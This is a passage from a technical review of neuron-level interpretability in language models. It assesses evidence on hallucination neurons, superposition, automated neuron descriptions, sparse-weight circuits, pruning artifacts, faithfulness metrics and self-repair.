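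The controls were classifiers trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the H-neuron classifier correctly classified 76.9% of answers to new trivia questions, against 62.0% for the random-neuron classifier. It also did better on biomedical questions (71.0% against 56.0%), although it was trained only on trivia. One exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where the H-neuron classifier did worse than the random-neuron classifier (43.1% against 50.6%).

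This is good evidence that the H-neurons' activity predicts wrong answers, but it may not cause them. The neurons might, for example, respond to obscure names. Gao and colleagues therefore multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give in to a user's doubts and obey harmful instructions. However, they used random neurons as a control only in the prediction experiment, and tripling the activations of any neurons might disturb a model in some of these ways.

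*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports an intervention with such a control in three models, using 200 held-out questions per subject area. Setting the H-neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance, and scaling random neurons had almost no effect. The paper concludes that the activity of H-neurons indicates hallucination but cannot be used to control it. The two studies measured different behaviours, so H-neurons could still influence how readily a model complies with a request.

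Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, also found that the neurons predict hallucinations, this time in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. They then scaled the neurons on 500 held-out questions per model, with five random seeds. For comparison, they used equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers. These are the shares of correct answers:

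| Model and questions | Intact | Chosen neurons at zero | Chosen neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia (9 neurons) | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical (7 neurons) | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The table gives weaker support than Cavus and colleagues claim for a small but real causal effect beyond the random baseline. Their significance test compares the intact model with the model after the chosen neurons are set to zero, and leaves out the random neurons. On trivia, zeroing the random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the chosen ones. On biomedical questions, zeroing the random neurons changed accuracy by twice as much as zeroing the chosen ones, and in the opposite direction.

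The effect is also in the wrong direction, because removing neurons that cause hallucinations should make more answers correct. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight in the classifier, while Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. Some of the nine neurons may therefore indicate a correct answer.

Their more convincing result is about which neurons the search selects. Of 22 chosen neurons in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the search had left out. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, a sparse classifier may put all its weight on one of them, and slightly different data can lead it to choose the other. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on resampled trivia data, the typical overlap was equivalent to two sets of ten neurons sharing about six. The classifier can therefore be accurate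 even though the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary.

### What a convincing claim has to report

The minimum control is a random set of neurons that matches the chosen set in number and layer. One random set isn't enough when the effects are as small as in the hallucination studies. A researcher could draw 100 random sets and report how many have a larger effect than the chosen set. This would be more informative than a significance test against the intact model, which almost any set of neurons can pass if there are enough prompts.

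Stricter controls rule out more specific explanations. Dai and colleagues used the most active neurons as a control, to test whether high activity alone explains the effect. The arithmetic study used neurons that matter for other examples of the task, to test whether the chosen neurons are important everywhere. Cavus and colleagues also propose intervening on neurons that correlate strongly with the chosen ones, but have not yet run this test. If the correlated neurons have the same effect, the claim should be about the whole group.

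Researchers should also report the effect on the model's answers as well as on probabilities or logits, and explain how the number of neurons was determined. "Four neurons per fact" means little if the search adjusts its threshold until it finds about four. Repeating the search on resampled data, as Cavus and colleagues did, shows how far the choice of neurons depends on the sample.

Showing that neurons are specific to a behaviour requires results on other tasks, measured in the same way. If ablating a set of neurons lowers accuracy by 30 points on addition and by 28 on every other task, the neurons matter for the model in general. Closely related tasks are the most informative. For the greater-than task, these include prompts that call for a smaller year, and for recalling a fact, they include recalling other facts with the same relation. Tests on ordinary text are also necessary to check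 for general damage.

These tests must use inputs that were not used to search for the neurons or to choose the search's settings. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of their classifier's penalty partly by how well the model answered trivia questions with the H-neurons suppressed. Good performance on those questions is therefore not independent evidence that suppression is harmless.

New examples from the same template are also too easy a test. Niu and colleagues showed this with ROME, a method that edits a fact by rewriting the weights of an MLP block. ROME changed the intended answer in at least 96% of cases in two models, but the change often didn't carry over to other wordings. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the model named Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In another example, the edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but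 a dentist for tooth pain.

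## Neurons that serve several functions

Many neurons are polysemantic, so a neuron that affects one behaviour often has other uses in the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A circuit for naming capitals could rightly include such a neuron, but the label "capital neuron" would describe only a small part of what it does.

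### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network in superposition represents more features (properties of the text) than it has neurons. Each feature has its own pattern of activation, and the patterns overlap. This works if the features are sparse, meaning each one is absent from most inputs, so few occur together.

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to record whether a passage contains a city, a date or computer code. A city activates neuron 1, a date activates neuron 2, and code activates both. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the two activations, the next layer can recover the features by computing

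city = ReLU(*n*₁ − *n*₂)

date = ReLU(*n*₂ − *n*₁)

code = ReLU(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 1)

| Passage contains | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | City | Date | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a city | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a date | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| code | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a city and a date | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a city and code | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first three rows are correct. In the fourth, the next layer computes a false positive for code from a city and a date, and in the fifth its value for code is too high. Researchers call such errors interference. If each feature occurs in 1% of passages, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 3 passages out of 10,000. If each occurs in half of all passages, two or more occur together half the time, which is too often for the scheme to work.

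Neuron 1 responds to cities and code, and neuron 2 responds to dates and code. Neither has a single meaning, but together they distinguish the three features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn such schemes in training. One of its models has to squeeze five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, gives the equations as

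*h* = W*x*

*x*′ = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + *b*)

where *x* lists the features, *h* holds the two numbers and *x*′ is the reconstruction. As the features become sparser, from always present to absent 90% of the time, the trained model stores more of them in *h*. The two numbers in *h* have no nonlinearity of their own, so they resemble coordinates of the residual stream more than MLP neurons. The example with cities and code shows that superposition is also possible in neurons whose activations never fall below zero.

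Random starting weights can also produce polysemantic neurons, even when a network has more neurons than features, according to a proof by Lecomte and colleagues cited in the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024). Some neurons have only one meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* suggests that a network may reserve single neurons for its most important or frequent features and store the rest in superposition. The survey also reports experiments in which early layers held many features in superposition, while middle layers had dedicated neurons for some high-level features.

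### Labels that change with the text

Researchers often label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most, so the label depends on which texts they searched. Neuron 1 in the example would look like a city neuron if they searched travel guides and a code neuron if they searched software manuals.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, described this problem in a real model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and listed the ten sentences in each collection that gave a chosen "neuron" its highest values. Their neurons are the 768 coordinates of the final layer's output vector for a marker at the start of each sentence, not MLP hidden units.

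The Quora questions that activated coordinate 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

Two annotators read each list without knowing whether it held top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top sentences for coordinates, but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, though the sample was only 25 coordinates. Random directions in the vector space gave patterns just as often (82% of lists), so a clear theme among the top sentences is no evidence that a coordinate is a meaningful unit. We would expect coordinates and random directions to look alike because the architecture does not single out the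 axes of this vector. MLP neurons might do better than random directions, but Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test them.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" proposes three causes for the illusion. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in one dataset have little in common with those in another. Sentences that lie close together also tend to share a topic, which gives almost any list of top sentences a theme. Finally, annotators can see patterns that aren't there, and the average number they found ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 per list, depending on the annotator.

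Some coordinates had a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of the pairs of word and coordinate. If the order of the groups were random, this would happen for less than one pair in a million. They recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

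### Do written descriptions predict what a neuron does?

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then measuring the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most later work on automatic descriptions builds on this procedure.

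In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 neuron descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, a level that only 0.6% of neurons reached. In test sentences, the neurons were active on 64% of the words that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the words that activated the neurons fit the descriptions. For example, one neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The 50% figure may understate the descriptions' accuracy, because the test counts any activation above zero. Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher scores were not more accurate.

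The score can miss such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in 1% of excerpts, there is about a 5% chance that the five random ones include it and reveal the mistake.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons have the effects that their descriptions suggest. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing its activation with the one it has when the sentence says "2000" should change the answer to 2001. On tasks about numbers, verb tense and places, neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones, with a partial exception for numbers. Neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test sentences did far better. No single neuron changed an answer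 as predicted, but that would require one neuron to carry the whole concept. The comparison with random neurons is a fairer test, and it suggests that the descriptions were little help in finding the neurons that affect the answers.

Newer methods give each neuron several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list everything that might explain a neuron's most activating texts, split the list into separate conditions and group similar ones. It then rewrites the description of each group to predict the activations better. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in the smaller Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts depend on how it groups the conditions, and it uses only texts with high activations, so it may miss weaker responses. The correlation between predicted and real activations averaged between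 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model and layer, and even 0.66 accounts for less than half of the variation in a neuron's activation.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) starts from a neuron's weights instead of the texts that activate it most. Multiplying a weight vector by the matrix that produces the logits gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. If the neuron has one clear meaning, a few related tokens tend to get extreme values, which gives the numbers a high kurtosis. For a neuron with several meanings, the method searches for vectors that are close to the original but have a higher kurtosis. It repeats the search 50 times, each time ignoring the tokens it has already found. The resulting vectors are called "vocabulary channels" (unrelated to attention channels), and a language model describes each one.

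They tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B:

| Test | Vocabulary channels | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that fit the description activate the neuron more than other texts do | 46% to 71% | 17% to 25% |
| A language model picks the right description for an activating text out of five | 49% to 60% | 20% |

They also removed one channel at a time from a neuron's weights. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts assigned to the removed channel and hardly changed on others. Part of this result comes from the set-up. They assign each text to the channel it matches most closely, so removing that channel will tend to lower the activation most, whatever the channel means.

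Merging the channel descriptions into one per neuron usually produced better descriptions than those based on top texts, as judged by another language model. Against the strongest of these competitors, the merged descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons on texts with moderately high activations. Descriptions are therefore now much better than chance, but a large share still fail, and a researcher can't infer from a description alone what a neuron does in a circuit.

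### Assigning concepts to ranges of activation

If a neuron responds to several concepts at different strengths, its activation level may indicate which one is present. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider and colleagues propose assigning each concept to a range of a neuron's activations rather than to the whole neuron. They use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the residual stream, not an MLP hidden unit.

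They first measured how many coordinates matter for more than one concept. For each class in a dataset, such as positive film reviews, they ranked the coordinates by their average absolute value on texts of that class and selected the top 30%. In a GPT-2 model trained to classify IMDB film reviews, more than 60% of the coordinates selected for one class were also selected for the other. Two random selections of 30% would share 30% of their members, so this is about twice the overlap expected by chance.

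This overlap is weak evidence of polysemanticity. A coordinate that is 5 on every positive review and −5 on every negative one would encode a single concept, sentiment, but the method would count it as polysemantic because its absolute value is high for both classes. The method would also count a coordinate as polysemantic if it were large on every text.

For the ranges, let μ be a coordinate's average activation on texts of one class and σ its standard deviation. The range for this class is

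[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

with τ = 2.5, which covers about 98.8% of a normal distribution. To suppress the class, the method sets a coordinate to zero only when its activation falls in the range. Suppose that a coordinate averages 4.0 on sports news and 1.0 on business news, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The sports range runs from 3.0 to 5.0, so the method removes nearly all the sports activations and leaves the business ones alone. If the business average were 3.0, about half of the business activations would fall in the sports range and disappear as well.

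Haider and colleagues applied this to the second-to-last layer of several models and compared it with setting the same coordinates to zero on every text. They chose 50% of the coordinates in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Target class, whole coordinates | Other classes, whole coordinates | Target class, ranges | Other classes, ranges |
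|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 10.3 | 73.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 69.6 | 79.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Zeroing ranges suppresses the target class about as well as zeroing whole coordinates and does less damage to the other classes. It also does less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text, raising perplexity (lower is better) from 7.0 to about 8, compared with about 12 for whole coordinates. Some reduction in damage is almost guaranteed, because the range method zeroes only some of the values that the whole-coordinate method does. The side effects in Llama are still severe, with losses of 48 to 66 points on the other classes.

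The ranges in Llama probably overlap too much to separate the concepts cleanly. On the emotion dataset, the activations for two classes overlapped by more than 75% in 42% of comparisons and by less than 25% in only 4%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fully separate the concepts. They also fit and test the ranges on the same kind of text, so the ranges could shift between datasets, as the meaning of BERT's coordinates did. MLP neurons may need a different kind of range, because GELU pushes most negative inputs close to zero, which skews the distribution of activations.

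### A neuron's role in a task and its general function

A circuit search can establish a neuron's role in a task, meaning how it affects the model's answers to the task's prompts. The neuron's general function is what it does across all the text the model processes, and one task samples only a small part of that text.

The two-neuron example shows that a search can keep a neuron that is inactive on the feature in the prompt. Suppose the prompts mention a city and the twin prompts contain code instead. The activations are (1, 0) on a prompt and (1, 1) on its twin. Patching neuron 1 changes nothing, while patching neuron 2 changes the next layer's readout from city to code, so the search keeps neuron 2 and drops neuron 1. This is correct for the task, but it would be wrong to call neuron 2 a city neuron, because it is inactive on cities. If the twin prompts contained none of the three features,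 the search would keep neuron 1 and drop neuron 2.

The same distinction may explain why automatic descriptions missed the roles of Arora and colleagues' addition neurons. The descriptions were based on ordinary text and the experiment used only sums, so a neuron's description and the role found for it in addition could both be accurate. To find out what such a neuron does, a researcher would have to record its activations on several large collections of text, ablate it where it is active and see which predictions change.

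The general function matters most when editing the model, because changing a neuron affects all its uses. Setting neuron 1 to zero would remove the city feature, but it would also change the pattern for code from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which the next layer processes as a date.

### Can a set be specific when its members are not?

Defenders of neuron circuits can reply that a circuit is a set of neurons, and the set can be specific to a task even if each neuron in it has other uses. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 500 features, and each feature activates ten neurons chosen at random. Each neuron then serves five features on average, but any two features share only 0.1 neurons on average. Ablating the ten neurons of one feature therefore removes all of that feature and, on average, 1% of any other.

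This arithmetic depends on having many neurons and little overlap. In the two-neuron example, strong activity in both neurons at once usually means code, but ablating the pair also removes cities and dates. The arithmetic also assumes that later layers add up the contributions of a feature's neurons. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that concepts can combine nonlinearly, in which case losing one neuron in ten could do more than 10% of the damage of losing all ten.

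Experiments by Huang and colleagues partly support the reply. No single neuron had the predicted effect, but in the first layer of GPT-2 XL, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. However, that is about 1,280 neurons, which is not a small set. Huang and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a concept from several neurons at once. With 16 neurons whose descriptions matched the concept, the classifiers reached an F1 score (an average of the two accuracy measures used for single neurons) of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for one neuron. With 16 random neurons they reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their descriptions added little.

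Neuron sets found for related behaviours differ widely in how much they overlap. The knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found for facts with different relations hardly overlap, while the sets that Nikankin and colleagues found for two arithmetic operators share most of their neurons. A small overlap makes it more plausible that each set is specific to its behaviour but doesn't establish it, since ablating either of two sets that share no neurons could still damage the same unrelated task.

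## Why a small neuron circuit may not be the model's mechanism

A search over neurons returns one set that passes a test, but other sets may pass it too. The chosen set may also pass only because everything around it is ablated, relying on a computation that the intact model never uses. Both risks grow as the units get smaller, because the search has more sets to choose from and can adjust the combined effect of the chosen units more precisely.

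GPT-2 small has about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible sets of ten components (attention heads or MLP blocks) and about 10³⁹ possible sets of ten MLP neurons. If one set in 10²⁰ passed a test by coincidence, we would expect about 10¹⁹ sets of neurons to pass but no sets of components.

### Two circuits with the same score

Suppose that five neurons contribute additively to the logit difference and that ablating a neuron sets its contribution to zero.

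| Neuron | A | B | C | D | E | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 3 |

The circuit {A} scores 3, as the full model does, so its faithfulness is 1. The circuit {B, C} also scores 3, although it shares no neuron with {A}. Both circuits also pass the completeness test, since ablating A leaves 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0 and ablating B and C leaves 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. When contributions are additive, ablating any set that accounts for the whole score leaves 0, so the completeness test adds no information. Five of the 32 possible sets pass both tests.

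Testing on new prompts can distinguish the two circuits. If only B and C are active on another kind of prompt, {B, C} still matches the full model on those prompts, while {A} scores 0. But a search for the smallest circuit on the original prompts would always return {A}.

An optimised mask can even produce an ability that the model lacks. Imagine an MLP block in which 1,500 neurons each add 0.01 to the logit difference and 1,500 others each subtract 0.01. The block as a whole contributes nothing, so a search over blocks gains nothing by keeping it. A mask that keeps 300 of the positive neurons and removes all the other neurons produces a logit difference of 3.

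Trained networks also contain many circuits that reproduce the network's behavior on their own. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways on average. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

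These counts probably overstate the number of different mechanisms, since adding a connection that does nothing to a circuit produces one that is counted separately. The circuits also had to pass only an accuracy test, not an ablation test. But many of the readings describe different algorithms, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit did not single one out. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models learn far more tasks than that, which may limit the problem, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

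Someone who only wants to predict or control a model's answers can use any explanation that works, but a claim about how the model computes those answers needs evidence against other explanations.

### Transformers trained with few connections

One response is to train models that have fewer possible circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. (The first author is not the Gao of *H-Neurons*.) They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept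 over many coordinates.

The nodes are single MLP neurons, attention channels and coordinates of the residual stream. A coordinate counts as one node where a block reads it and another where a block writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight, so a path from one coordinate through one neuron to another coordinate has three nodes and two edges. The axes for channels and coordinates are arbitrary in an ordinary transformer, but here the constraint on the weights favors these axes, because mixing them would make zero weights nonzero.

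To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. Each node gets a trainable number and stays in the circuit if that number is positive. This on-off rule has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth sigmoid instead. The loss is the task error plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept.

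Every node outside the circuit is fixed at its mean over the training text. This removes more information than using the IOI averages does, because it also removes what all the prompts of one task have in common. The target is a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Gao and colleagues tuned the search settings over 256 pruning runs for each model and task, which selected strongly for small circuits that meet this target.

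At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicts Python code equally well. When Gao and colleagues ablated the circuits and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the tasks fell severely. But counting edges favours sparse models, because ten inputs and ten neurons have 100 edges between them in a dense model and perhaps only a few in a sparse one.

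Removing weights after training does not seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that circuits in vision transformers contained 7.3% of the nodes (attention heads and MLP units) in the dense model, and between 0.45 and 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned models.

### A circuit with nine connections

In the string-closing task, the prompt contains an opening quote, and the model has to produce the matching closing quote. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

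1. Two neurons in the first MLP block, numbers 863 and 2790, detect the two kinds of opening quote. Six edges connect them to the coordinates that they read and write.
2. Together they write to coordinate 985, which is positive for both kinds of quote, and to coordinate 460, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. One edge runs from coordinate 985 to a key channel of head 82 in layer 10. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote.
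4. One edge runs from coordinate 460 to a value channel of the same head, which carries the kind of quote to the last token.
5. The last edge runs from the value channel to coordinate 83, which determines which closing quote becomes more likely.

(The text of the paper calls 985 and 460 neurons, but its diagram shows them as coordinates of the residual stream.)

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in the whole model, and 32 of them are not part of this circuit. Gao and colleagues also tested parts of the account on ordinary code. Making the query constant everywhere raised the loss only 18% as much as setting it to zero, so treating it as a constant is a fair simplification. Coordinate 83 was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. However, they chose this node as a good example, and not all nodes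 are so clear.

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. This account predicts errors on longer inputs. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the cut-off is 0.07. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. In 40 tokens they give 0.05, and the model writes only one.

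The full, unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and its errors varied with the activation of the coordinate that holds the average. Extra open brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite mistake. The search had not optimised for either result, so both are better evidence than the circuit's score. Gao and colleagues report that dense models of similar ability also err on long lists. Those models may compute an average too, but the shared error does not show that they have the same circuit.

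The published bracket circuit is less complete than the quote circuit. It leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, and Gao and colleagues rescaled two activations by hand after removing parts they considered redundant.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. To study existing dense models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the sparse and dense models. When they changed the quote signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote instead of a double one. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

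They acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test. Their circuits do not fully meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which requires that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting the result, and that values with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable. They expect the unusual activations caused by mean ablation to harm a circuit more often than help it, so they think the test is unlikely to make circuits look too small. This is plausible for a random set of nodes, but less convincing for a set chosen by an optimiser, which can find the rare combinations that help.

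### What pruning can create

In early 2026, another researcher replicated the training and pruning on models of simple stories and examined whether the circuits match the full model. There were three tasks:

| Task | Example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | a clause about Rita, followed by a comma | "he" or "she" |
| Simplified IOI | "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" | "him" or "her", to match the first name |
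| Punctuation | a short sentence without its final mark | question mark or full stop |

The replication, which counted nodes instead of edges, mostly reproduced the main result that sparse models have smaller circuits. The result held on the first two tasks, but on the third only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. Setting nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their means, so the remaining experiments used zeros.

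Four findings suggest that pruning had changed the computation. The first comes from a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The full model has no reason to follow this rule, yet a pruned circuit of about 30 nodes gave the correct word a probability of over 95%. The ordinary pronoun task took about ten nodes, so the method does find real abilities more easily, but 30 is still few for an ability the model does not have.

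One pronoun circuit lacked an attention pattern that the full model uses. In the full model, a head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contained none of that head's query or key channels, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its value channels were active almost only on names.

Some nodes also had different roles before and after pruning. One node in an IOI circuit had negative activations on female names in the pruned model and positive activations on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In the full model, its activation did not predict the final punctuation mark, so it could not have helped the model choose one.

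A small circuit can also do well on the prompts used to find it but fail on new ones. The search for IOI circuits used only prompts in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. The opposite-gender rule is always wrong when both people have the same gender, whereas the full model was right on 81% of such prompts. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found only the opposite-gender rule.

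Normalisation may explain part of the problem. In a made-up example, the full model's final residual stream has 6 units in the direction of the right answer and 8 at right angles to it. Its length is 10, so after division by the length the right answer gets 0.6. A circuit keeps only 1 unit in the right direction, a sixth of the original signal, and 0.5 at right angles. Its residual stream has a length of about 1.12, so the right answer gets a higher score, 0.89. When the replication fixed the normalisation at its values from the full model, circuits with the same loss were much larger. They followed the right rule on new prompts more often in the larger model but less often in the smaller one, so this change doesn't fully solve the problem.

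The replication says less about the original circuits because it set pruned nodes to zero rather than to their mean activations. Using means might have made the circuits more faithful, though the pronoun task would have required about 100 nodes. The results are evidence against the pruning method, and especially against treating a small circuit with a low loss as proof of a mechanism. They don't settle whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted errors in the full model, which would be unlikely if the circuit were an artifact of pruning.

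In the discussion that followed, a researcher who decomposes models in a different way reported a similar problem. If a search may completely ablate most of a large graph, it can remove sets of important nodes whose effects cancel out. The proposed remedy is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to break it. The circuit then has to work under many different ablations. The adversary needs limits, because it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

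### Scores that depend on the ablation

The choice of ablation also affects circuits made of whole components. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the hand-found IOI circuit, which originally had a faithfulness score of 87%, varying one choice at a time. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores, with a median well above 100% when they kept the circuit's token positions. Replacing activations with those from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with means, and ignoring token positions lowered scores further. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

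Even the order of averaging can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Computing a percentage for each prompt (75% and 500%) and then averaging gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave much higher scores for the IOI circuit, and that scores varied widely between prompts. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still behave unlike the model on many prompts.

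A low score under a different ablation doesn't always mean the circuit is wrong. Miller and colleagues point out that a circuit tested with zero ablation has to do more of the task than one tested with mean ablation, because zero ablation also removes the information that a name should come next.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness at least selects the better of two available circuits. They compared circuits of equal size, produced by the same search method for the same task. For most tasks, the better circuit was the one that gave the full model's answer on more unseen prompts, with activations from other prompts outside the circuit. They then counted how often KL divergence favoured the worse one. These are the percentages for four tasks in pretrained language models:

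| Search method | Activations from other prompts | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Learned edge masks | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

A random choice would be wrong about half the time, apart from ties, so faithfulness is informative, though much less so with zeros. The errors in the first column are also mostly small. The worse circuit matched one or two fewer answers in 100 on average, and with 100 test prompts some of these differences could be chance. With zeros, the average loss for learned masks was almost 12 points.

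Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which change the inputs of the remaining nodes. In 100 misranked pairs of circuits, they restored some of these signals to their values in the full model. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that made faithfulness favour the better circuit, and it also worked on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair and had selected the pairs beforehand, so 96% is not an estimate for misrankings in general. The result is still good evidence that signals outside a circuit can determine which circuit looks best.

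Their standard for a better circuit is based on behaviour under ablation, so two circuits with different mechanisms could do equally well on it. Faithfulness sometimes misranks circuits even by this modest standard. Most of these circuits consist of edges between whole components, and a search over neurons would include many more candidates that faithfulness could misrank.

### Self-repair

Ablating one neuron at a time can also understate its effect, because later nodes often make up for part of what a missing node did. Researchers call this self-repair, and the backup name movers in the IOI circuit are an example. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer during factual recall made another attention layer increase its effect. The model in this experiment, Chinchilla 7B, was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches units off during training. Self-repair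 can therefore arise without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as its cause.

Later nodes can also compensate by doing less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes nodes that partly cancel an earlier node's output and stop when that node is removed. Small sets of MLP neurons often do this. Suppose node P adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and neuron N responds to P by subtracting 1.4. Removing P also stops N's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6.

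| Run | From P | From N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| P ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N ablated | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Ablating P lowers the total by only 0.6, although P writes 2.0. A ranking based on ablation would put P below a neuron that adds 1.0 with nothing offsetting it. The 0.6 correctly measures the effect of removing P, but not what P contributes when the model runs normally.

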